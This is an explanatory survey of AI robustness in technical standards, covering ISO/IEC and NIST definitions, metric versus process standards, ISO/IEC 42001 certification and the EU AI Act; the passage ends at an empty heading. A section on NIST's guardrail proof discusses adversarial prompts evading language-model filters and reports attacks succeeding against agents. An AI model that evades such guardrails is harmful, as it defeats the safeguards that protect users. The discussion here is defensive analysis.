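# AI robustness in technical standards: definitions, metrics and the gap from measured performance

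## Standards bodies and their definitions of robustness, resilience and reliability

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements, methods or definitions agreed by a recognised body. People use it voluntarily unless a law refers to it. The best-known standards make objects such as plugs and screw threads fit together. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) deal mostly with terms and procedures. Developers, buyers and inspectors can use them to share one vocabulary, and sometimes one set of tests, for judging whether a system is fit to use.

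A system is robust if it keeps its level of performance when its inputs or conditions change. It is reliable if it performs its intended function consistently over a stated time and under stated conditions. It is resilient if it keeps working through a failure or an attack, or recovers from it. The words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but confusing them can cause harm in a contract or a statute.

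Suppose developers train and test a program that flags probable pneumonia on separate sets of chest X-rays from one hospital, then sell it to a second hospital with different scanners and patients. The test result provides little evidence of how well the program will work at the second hospital. Anyone who wants to require that it work well there needs a definition to cite, and the standards bodies that have written one do not fully agree.

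### Standards, reports, frameworks and laws

Standards bodies publish several kinds of document under similar-looking numbers, and only some contain requirements. An International Standard can contain them, marked with "shall", and a developer who claims to conform must meet every one that applies. A technical specification (TS) covers a subject on which the committee expects its text to change. A technical report (TR) only provides information. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), numbered TR 24029-1, is a technical report that surveys ways of assessing neural networks and contains no requirements for developers to meet.

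Guidelines and frameworks come from a single organisation, often a government agency, without a vote among countries. The main American example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 December 2026 called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", so the wording of version 1.0 may not last.

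Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness. Following a standard does not by itself fulfil a legal duty like this one. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of the international AI vocabulary, warns inside its cover that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

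### From an international text to a national one

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes the international standards on AI. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as DIN for Germany, BSI for the United Kingdom and ANSI for the United States. They send experts to draft the standards, and they comment and vote on the drafts. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was preparing 48 more.

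The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC handle AI through their joint committee, JTC 21. It writes standards, primarily to support EU legislation, and also adopts texts from SC 42. Portail Qualité reported that the committee had published 18 standards and had 35 under way.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually known as ISO/IEC 22989, illustrates how an international standard becomes a national one in Europe. It was published in July 2022, and BSI issued it as a British Standard that September. On 26 June 2023 CEN approved the same text without modification. The national bodies of 34 countries then had until December 2023 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. According to the BSI edition, BSI only had to renumber the text it already had. The 34 countries include the United Kingdom, Switzerland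 and Türkiye, because the duty comes from membership of CEN or CENELEC, not of the EU. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), the European edition of ISO/IEC 25059, followed the same process, with a deadline of February 2025.

Outside Europe, adoption is optional. In January 2022, India adopted an SC 42 technical report word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on the recommendation of the country's AI committee. Either way, SC 42's vague wording ends up unchanged in dozens of national catalogues. European adoption does not by itself give that wording legal force, which requires a separate step under EU law.

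### The definitions side by side

The exact wording of ISO/IEC 22989 appears in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page where committee members set the terms from their documents side by side. The most recent text of ISO/IEC 25059 is the draft second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), on which voting closed in March 2026. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third chapter of its framework, gives the American definitions.

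| Document | Robustness | Resilience | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | "ability of a system to recover operational condition quickly following an incident" | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" |
| ISO/IEC 25059, draft second edition, from CEN | how far a system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" | no place in the quality model; fault tolerance and recoverability come closest | performance of set functions, in set conditions, for a set period, as in the general software standard ISO/IEC 25010 |
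| TR 24029-1, from ISO/IEC | same wording as ISO/IEC 22989, plus a note that hardware failure counts as a circumstance | no definition | no definition |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, from NIST | ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | withstanding unexpected adverse events or changes, or keeping functions going and degrading "safely and gracefully" | ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions |

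The definitions in the first column are worded similarly, but "any" is a much stricter requirement than "a variety of". Nobody can build a system that meets the ISO/IEC wording if it is read literally. A pneumonia classifier that receives an entirely black image, for example, has nothing to diagnose. One such failure refutes a claim of robustness under any circumstances, and no number of successful tests can confirm it. A developer can meet the NIST wording, but only because it is so loose that tests under three kinds of lighting count as a variety. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces a more concrete software-engineering definition from 2010, of robustness as correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions, and a tester can at least start from those two items.

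In its commentary, NIST also states that a robust system should keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings, a requirement the ISO/IEC definitions lack. On that reading, a classifier that recognises an image as unusual and passes it to a radiologist is robust to some degree, even though it does not diagnose the image itself.

The standards bodies disagree more about resilience. SC 42 defines it only as fast recovery, so a system that never goes down cannot demonstrate it. NIST's main definition also includes withstanding adverse events, but a few lines later NIST describes resilience as the ability "to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event", which covers only recovery. Systems engineers tend to use the broader sense. The draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 9837 (2024) includes anticipating, resisting, adapting to and recovering from disruption, and notes that what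 a system has to deliver under adversity can differ from what it delivers normally. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), from which NIST took or adapted its wording, deliberately keeps more than one definition of some characteristics for use in different domains. Methods for assessing resilience are less developed than the definitions. The proposal for a specification, ISO/IEC's *Resilience Assessment of AI Systems* (2025), only reached its first ballot in November 2025.

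The documents also arrange the properties differently. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a hierarchy of characteristics and sub-characteristics that buyers can check requirements against. It places robustness under reliability, alongside availability and fault tolerance. ISO/IEC 22989 gives robustness, reliability and resilience separate clauses at the same level. NIST discusses robustness under the heading "Valid and Reliable" and pairs resilience with security. The nesting in ISO/IEC 25059 is a little odd because reliability there concerns specified conditions while robustness concerns any circumstances, so the sub-characteristic is broader than the characteristic that contains it. The hierarchy still works as a checklist, but using one of its terms alone can cause confusion. A tender that requires "reliability" also requires robustness under ISO/IEC 25059, but arguably not under ISO/IEC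 22989.

The X-ray classifier could be reliable without being robust. Suppose it has run for two years at the hospital that supplied its training images, finding the same share of pneumonias every month and never crashing. At the second hospital, which takes many of its images at the bedside with portable machines, it misses a third of the cases it would have caught at the first. A competitor's classifier that finds the same share of cases at both hospitals and on every scanner is robust, but it is not resilient if a storage server failure stops it one night and the staff need four days to get it running again because nobody planned for an outage.

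Those verdicts hold under the plain meanings of the words, but the published definitions give grounds to contest both. ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as part of reliability, so the first classifier also falls short on reliability. NIST ties reliability to the conditions of expected use, so whether the first classifier is reliable under its definition depends on whether those conditions included the second hospital. The note in TR 24029-1 counts hardware failure among the circumstances in which a robust system must maintain its performance, so the second classifier is not robust in that sense.

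### Robustness of what

None of the four definitions identifies which performance has to stay stable, or against which changes. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call these two gaps "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system at all until someone has filled both. A line of notation shows what is missing. Write m(D) for the system's score on data from normal conditions, using some chosen metric m, and m(D_t) for its score on data under a change t. The system is robust if

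m(D) − m(D_t) ≤ e, for every t in T,

where T is the set of changes that count and e is the largest drop that anyone will accept. "Any circumstances" puts everything into T, "a variety" puts in something unnamed, and neither phrase supplies m. As for e, NIST leaves both metrics and threshold values to human judgment. Tamponi and colleagues would tie the tolerance to the risk of the use, with less room in clinical decisions than elsewhere.

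ISO/IEC 22989 defines "performance" broadly as a "measurable result", and a note extends this to qualitative findings. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 instead uses functional correctness, meaning correct results with the needed degree of precision, which excludes speed and user satisfaction. It does not specify which of the many measures of correctness to use, and one can improve while another worsens.

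In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients at the first hospital have pneumonia. The classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 50%. At the second hospital, only 20 of 1,000 patients are ill. The classifier distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones as well as before, so it catches 18 and wrongly flags 98. Accuracy is still 90%, but precision falls to about 16%. A developer who reports accuracy can call the system perfectly robust, even though about five in six of the alarms that radiologists have to check are now false.

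Keeping a performance measure steady is useful only if the measure suits the application. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, where letting harmful material through is worse than blocking some harmless clips, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alerts in order to miss fewer thieves.

Unchanged output is also not enough for robustness. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft third part of the 24029 series, uses a separate term, stability, for output that stays the same under specified perturbations. A classifier that labels every patient healthy is perfectly stable, even though it misses every patient who is ill. Some changes should alter the output within limits, and the draft leaves the assessor to specify which behaviour to expect.

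### Robustness to what: perturbations and distribution shift

A perturbation is a change to a system's input or environment during testing. Natural perturbations are unintended, such as when a patient moves during a chest X-ray, the exposure is too short, or a pacemaker covers part of the lung. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes to make the system as likely as possible to give a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial input. For example, someone might alter an X-ray this way to support a false insurance claim.

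Robustness to natural perturbations and robustness to attack call for different evidence. For natural perturbations, it makes sense to ask how often they occur and how much they reduce performance on average. An attacker looks for the worst case and will use it every time, so average performance under random noise is very little evidence of safety from attack. Not every system needs protection from both. Tamponi and colleagues write that resistance to attack is crucial for self-driving cars but may not matter for an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus will spread.

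Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It can occur without any damaged inputs. In the calculation above, every X-ray at the second hospital could be flawless, and precision would still collapse because fewer patients were ill. Tamponi and colleagues use "distribution shift" as another name for the whole natural category, whereas the ISO/IEC draft classifies robustness by domain, the range of inputs that the system is supposed to handle. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult cases inside that range, while out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside it, or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions.

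The draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices, a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English are in-domain difficulties. Austrian German is out of distribution, and so is a user base that is 80% male if the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, even though the system can handle each individual voice. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers does not imply that its makers designed it for them, but an Austrian buyer can use the result to judge what to expect.

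The developer usually defines the domain, and therefore largely determines which failures count as defects. If the X-ray classifier's documentation gives its domain as chest X-rays of adults, the bedside images at the second hospital fall inside it, and the missed pneumonias are a defect in the product. Adding "from fixed scanners" to that definition would put the bedside images outside the domain, and the classifier would then be working as described despite missing the same pneumonias.

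## Deciding whether a standard should fix a metric or a process

Before anyone can test a system against the inequality m(D) − m(D_t) ≤ e, someone has to choose the metric m, the set of changes T and the largest acceptable drop e. A committee that writes a robustness standard is mostly deciding who makes these choices. In a metric standard, the committee makes some or all of them itself. In a process standard, it leaves them to the provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, and requires the provider to justify and record them.

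### Four ways to write the requirement

The strictest option is to fix both the metric and a pass mark, the numerical result a system must reach. For the pneumonia classifier, a committee could require that sensitivity, the share of ill patients the system detects, fall by no more than three percentage points on images from five named scanner models. An auditor who repeats the test on the same images should get nearly the same number the provider reported, provided there are enough images. Some Chinese standards already contain pass marks. The approach fails when the test leaves out something that matters. If the five models don't include the portable machines at the second hospital, a classifier that misses a third of the cases there still passes until the committee revises the standard.

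A committee can also fix the metric and leave out the pass mark. Every provider then measures the drop in the same way and publishes it. The auditor checks the measurement but has no grounds for failing anyone. A hospital can compare two classifiers and set its own limit, but this helps only if it can interpret the figures. A large hospital group may employ statisticians who know whether a five-point drop is tolerable. A rural clinic probably does not, and patients do not choose the software.

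A menu lists several test methods with rules for choosing among them. A provider might have to test against deliberate attacks if outsiders can alter the images, and against changes of scanner if it sells to more than one hospital. The auditor checks that the provider followed the rules in choosing a test and ran it properly. If the rules are loose, a provider can try every method and report the best result. In its request for standards under the AI Act (M/593), the European Commission asks for at least a menu. According to Tamponi and colleagues, a standard that cannot cover every purpose should offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them.

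A pure process standard contains no test, so the provider has to work out which changes its system will meet, choose metrics and limits, run tests, act on the results and repeat the cycle. The auditor reads the records and checks that staff followed the firm's own procedures. EN 18286, the European quality-management standard for the AI Act, is of this kind. A firm can follow a careful procedure and still get a poor result. Suppose the provider decides that missing a third of pneumonias in images from portable machines is acceptable because few customers use them. The provider would still pass the audit unless the standard lets the auditor reject that reasoning.

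### Lessons from older regulation

Regulators faced this choice long before AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three kinds of rule in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of American food, chemical and pollution rules. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or method a firm must use, performance-based rules prescribe a result, and management-based rules require a firm to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them. A pass mark for robustness is performance-based and a process standard is management-based. A requirement that all developers train their models on altered images would be technology-based. The parallel is imperfect because most of the rules in the study are binding law, whereas a firm can ignore a voluntary standard.

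Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right kind of rule depends on how easily a government can measure results and how much firms vary across the industry and over time. Performance-based rules suit cases where results are easy to measure, while technology-based rules suit similar firms with stable technology. Management-based rules suit the remaining cases, where results are hard to measure and firms differ, so the theoretical argument for them is largely that the alternatives are worse.

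AI developers differ widely and their technology changes quickly, which rules out most technology-based requirements. Whether anyone can measure the result easily depends on the system. A hospital with a few thousand X-rays and confirmed diagnoses can test a pneumonia classifier without much trouble, but nobody has an equivalent set of correct answers for everything people ask a general-purpose chatbot. Even for the classifier, a test score is a stand-in for what patients care about, the number of pneumonias the hospital misses. Coglianese and Lazer accept a stand-in if it correlates well with the real outcome, and the case for metrics depends heavily on that correlation.

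Where the condition holds, metrics let buyers compare providers and outside laboratories repeat the tests, and a firm cannot pass by writing better documents. Food safety shows why the last advantage matters. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system in which plants identify hazards at every stage of processing, set limits at critical points, monitor them and keep records. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year, but in about half of those visits the chosen product line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.

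Coglianese and Lazer also point out that the expertise a firm needs to find a hidden hazard lets it leave that hazard out of its plan. Private auditors do not fully solve this, because an auditor the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

And yet the food seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* in the meat that the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites later studies that link management-based rules to less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. The *Salmonella* result is encouraging for process standards, but the department could detect the fall only because it was also measuring an outcome.

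The best-known failure of a performance-based rule is the Volkswagen diesel scandal. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* recounts how the company evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), Coglianese compares this to schools that teach to the test, and notes that the law expressly banned devices for defeating it. Truck engine makers had earlier programmed their engines to run cleanly during the official test and save fuel on the road. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* compares their $83 million settlement with the $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen.

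An engineer can tune a classifier until it does well on the five scanner models named in a standard without breaking any rule, but this may not improve its performance on a sixth. The committee could keep the test images secret, but then outsiders could not repeat the test, and repeatability was much of its appeal.

A performance-based rule can also fail because nobody can check the result in time. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that came into force in January 1993. The country's leaky homes crisis followed. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated liability of 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars and reports that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based legislation. An inspector cannot see on completion day whether a wall will keep water out for twenty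 years. Auditors would face much the same problem if a standard required "robust" AI without providing a usable test.

Coglianese and Crum make the best case for process rules in AI. A regulator who sets a uniform test assumes a fairly stable class of products with well-understood problems. A skin cancer detector, a film recommender and a chatbot have too little in common to form such a class, and each may change within months. A rule that requires developers to find and control the risks of their own systems covers all three, still applies when the technology changes, and gives developers no fixed test to tune to.

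Coglianese and Crum also discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not classify her correctly. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more night-time testing. This is speculation, but it illustrates how a review could reveal that T omits an important condition, which a fixed metric cannot do.

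The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks. For example, they say a car's AI-assisted brakes should pass the same test as any other brakes. They also say regulators can combine the two kinds of rule. The pneumonia classifier is much more like the brakes than like a chatbot, so their argument allows a metric for it.

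### Two medical systems and a layered proposal

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness tests must differ even between systems that look alike. They compare two published studies of medical image classifiers, both using convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition. One detects kidney cancer in slides of stained tissue. Its researchers trained it on a public cancer archive, tested it on slides from Aachen, and attacked it with six methods at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a Shenzhen hospital and tested it on other Shenzhen images and an American collection.

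Both teams measured AUROC, the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen ill patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, before and after the change. The kidney team also counted how often its attacks succeeded. In the inequality, the two studies share a metric m but have different sets of changes T. A committee could therefore fix AUROC for both systems without specifying which changes they must withstand.

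The comparison is limited evidence because it shows only what two research teams chose to test, and each system may need other tests too. The kidney classifier also had to cope with slides from a new source, and a fraudster could alter a chest X-ray, so a cautious committee could require both tests for both systems and accept the extra testing. In the tuberculosis test, the Shenzhen images show confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones show features associated with it, so some of any drop in score could come from the change in what counts as a positive case.

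Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would define the terms, the principles and the minimum evidence required for every system. Domain standards, for healthcare or education for example, would list the perturbations that matter in that domain, explain their causes and guide the choice of tests. The European standards organisations would also maintain a "dynamic repository" of current good practice, including benchmarks and sandboxes (test environments that public authorities supervise). Providers could propose new methods and report how existing ones worked for them. These contributions would be informative only, so a provider could not create a requirement by submitting a test that its own product passes.

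This is a menu with an update mechanism, which helps because a fixed benchmark can become obsolete within months. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, yet expects the general ones to be clear enough for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider that combination hardly feasible. But their own plan needs many more documents from a standards process that has already missed its deadlines, as well as staff to keep the repository current. The OECD already runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as out of date.

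### Value judgements inside a metric

Choosing a metric involves judgements about acceptable harm as well as technical ones, even when a standard covers only one medical task. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) examine the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy" by following the development of a system that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They identify four choices that involve judgements about harm: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and where to set the threshold.

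The first example is an app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Suppose 20 people in a population of 10,000 have melanoma. A program that always answers "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate. The table compares it with two imaginary detectors.

| | Melanomas caught | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0 |
| Detector A | 18 of 20 | 499 | 95.0% | 0.07 |
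| Detector B | 14 of 20 | 100 | 98.9% | 0.21 |

Accuracy ranks the useless program first because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. One remedy is to count each missed cancer as U false alarms. Detector A then has a weighted error total of 2U + 499 and detector B has 6U + 100, so A is better when U is above about 100. Statistics can't determine whether one missed melanoma is worse than 100 unnecessary referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that the idea of an exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service is itself ethically controversial.

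Combined scores can hide the judgement. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, where recall is another name for sensitivity. The general version is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

and a β above 1 gives recall more weight. F1 ranks detector B well ahead, and β has to exceed about 8 before A overtakes it. A reader of a standard that specified F1 would have little chance of spotting that it had settled the question of unnecessary referrals. Reporting the metrics separately makes the trade-off visible, although someone must still decide how high each has to be.

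Developers also have to make judgements when choosing test data. They usually try to match the population's mix of patients, but matching sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once takes a very large collection. With a smaller one, they have to decide which groups to represent properly, and the overall score can hide poor results for groups such as Black women. If the collection contains several photographs of each patient, splitting it by patient gives a better estimate of performance on new patients but makes it harder to balance the types of image.

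The pass mark depends on how a system is used, even when the software is the same. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a detector replacing a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level of performance.

They conclude that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work across the AI Act's high-risk uses, and they expect the harmonised standards to focus on procedure. The argument is convincing against a single number for every use, but less so against a pass mark for one use, such as replacing that yearly check, where a committee could take medical advice and publish its value of U. A process standard still requires this judgement but leaves it to the provider, who usually gains from a lenient answer.

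Even a well-chosen pass mark is a poor guide to how a model performs for individuals. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, study models that have similar overall accuracy but make different predictions for the same person. Retraining a model from a different random starting point can be enough to cause such differences. Two melanoma detectors could therefore pass the same test and disagree about a particular patient. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that providers train several comparable models, measure how much they disagree on each case and report this to the organisations using the system, so that a person can review the disputed cases.

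### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced that a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. If the proof did establish that, it would be a strong argument against relying on any fixed robustness test.

The proof concerns guardrails, the filters and other controls that stop a language model from answering forbidden requests. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents them as a checker C, a program that takes a statement T and a possible proof p and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement T, concerning the forbidden prompts, such that

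C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

One version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. Another covers real systems, which can take in only a finite amount of text at once. Both assume that everything the system does is computation.

The unlimited version adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and for a forbidden prompt x let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
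2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many x.
3. Suppose the checker could verify T for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker returned 1, and output that x.
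4. Such a program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to write down n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. It is a short program that outputs x, which contradicts T. The checker can therefore never verify T.

The statement that defeats the checker is about the length of computer programs, not about whether x is forbidden, and a filter can block x without any information about the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST's announcement repeats this, but the proof does not establish it. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is useless, but no prompt evades it, so a theorem about evasion would have to include some requirement to let legitimate prompts through. In the finite version, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, but nobody has the resources to go through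 them all.

The practical warning is still sound. Vassilev cites direct evidence from research in which prompt-based attacks succeeded almost every time against AI agents, which are models that take actions with tools. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer monitoring to fixed tests. Vassilev counts monitoring mechanisms among the guardrails, so any limit on a fixed filter also applies to a monitor.

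NIST bases its recommendations on a separate, economic argument that new attacks should be made to cost more than attackers can afford. It recommends that red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, search constantly for new attack prompts, that developers update the guardrails against each one, and that organisations prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This argument gives a standards committee a good reason to make any pass against a fixed list of attack prompts expire. It has little bearing on whether an X-ray classifier should have to pass a test on unfamiliar scanners.

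### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a process standard. It is the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the process as a required risk assessment, an impact assessment for systems with high potential impact, and a repeating cycle of planning, action, checking and improvement. Accredited bodies issue certificates, which typically last three years with annual audits.

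A certificate shows that an auditor found a documented process for identifying and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and that the same point appears in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies. That standard covers matters such as audit time, yearly surveillance and the suspension of certificates, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

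The certificate therefore leaves m, T and e for robustness unknown to the buyer. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the British company TVS SCS UK filled such gaps when it applied ISO/IEC 42001 to its AI assistant. The company matched the requirements to its existing information security system and defined its own metrics for monitoring the assistant. Another company could choose different metrics and be just as entitled to a certificate.

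The certificate still has some value to the second hospital, because it means the provider of the pneumonia classifier should have a written risk assessment. The hospital can ask to see it and check whether portable machines appear in it. Someone has to examine the classifier itself to learn how it performs on those machines. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for assessing the technical properties of one system. BSI (2025) lists both management-system certification and technical assessment of the product among its AI services. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes adding a separate diagnosis of the system to each audit finding, without changing the auditor's verdict on the organisation.

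Certification could still improve robustness indirectly, if firms with better procedures build better systems. No published study appears to test this by comparing certification with measured robustness. *CORTEX* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, citing one study from logistics and one from clinical settings. Both report gains in organisational resilience, reputation and customer trust after firms adopted the standard, but neither measures how the firms' AI systems perform. Comparing certified and uncertified firms would not settle the matter, because well-run firms may be more likely to seek certification. A better study would test several providers' pneumonia classifiers on images from an unfamiliar hospital, before and after some of those providers became certified.

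## The European Union's route from a legal duty to a robustness standard

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is optional for the provider of the pneumonia classifier, but if the provider sells the classifier in the European Union, the AI Act will legally require the product to be robust. The Act states this duty in general terms and relies on standards for the detail, as EU product law has done since 1985. *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of training slides from CEN and CENELEC, explains that legislation sets the goals and voluntary standards set out how to reach them.

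Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirement the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A provider that doesn't follow the standard can still sell its product, but has to show in some other way that it meets the law.

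### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Each system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life cycle. The article specifies no metric or number. Its second paragraph only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

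The paragraph on robustness requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that go on learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. Standards bodies try to separate robustness from resilience, but the drafters evidently did not. A backup server can meet part of this paragraph's requirement, but it would not help a classifier that misreads images from portable machines.

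The Act's next paragraph covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, and names poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually use "robustness" for resistance to both deliberate and non-deliberate disturbances. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to close this gap between legal and technical vocabulary. The gap matters in practice because JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has assigned the two paragraphs to different working groups, whose drafts are now at very different stages.

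Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness the provider tested for and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. The second hospital should therefore be able to look up what the provider tested. But the Act, like the ISO/IEC definitions, doesn't specify the metric m, the set of changes T or the acceptable drop e, so without a standard the provider chooses all three.

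### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

On 22 May 2023, a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, M/593. In 2025 it replaced M/593 with an amended version, M/613, which matches the final text of the Act and covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. The request calls for specifications that others can verify, with at least a list of options for robustness.

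The working groups of JTC 21 then write the drafts. Much of what is public about the European Commission's part in the drafting comes from its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission had seven officials registered with the committee as observers. These officials explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them, and the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as a standard fits the legislation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

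A finished draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments, which anyone may submit, and then vote. The draft passes only if enough national members support it and those members represent enough of the population. Traditionally, a second ballot on the final text, called the formal vote, followed.

The Commission's assessment comes next. In its *James Elliott Construction* ruling of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final drafts. For AI it will do this with its own staff, using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Three of the criteria bear directly on robustness:

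- The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests should be reproducible, and suitable for demonstrating compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company.

Taken literally, the last criterion rules out a pure process standard. It can hardly apply to quality management, where the Act itself requires an organisational system, but Article 15 is about the AI system. A robustness standard that only told providers to choose, run and document their own tests would have trouble meeting any of the three criteria. But the checklist doesn't require a pass mark, and a set of reproducible tests with firm rules for choosing among them could probably satisfy it.

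If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Until then, the standard has no legal effect under the Act, even if it is finished. After publication, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. In its reply, the Commission describes manufacturers who rely on a cited standard as "automatically deemed compliant". This slightly overstates their protection, since authorities can act against a compliant system that turns out to be dangerous.

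### What happened to the robustness text

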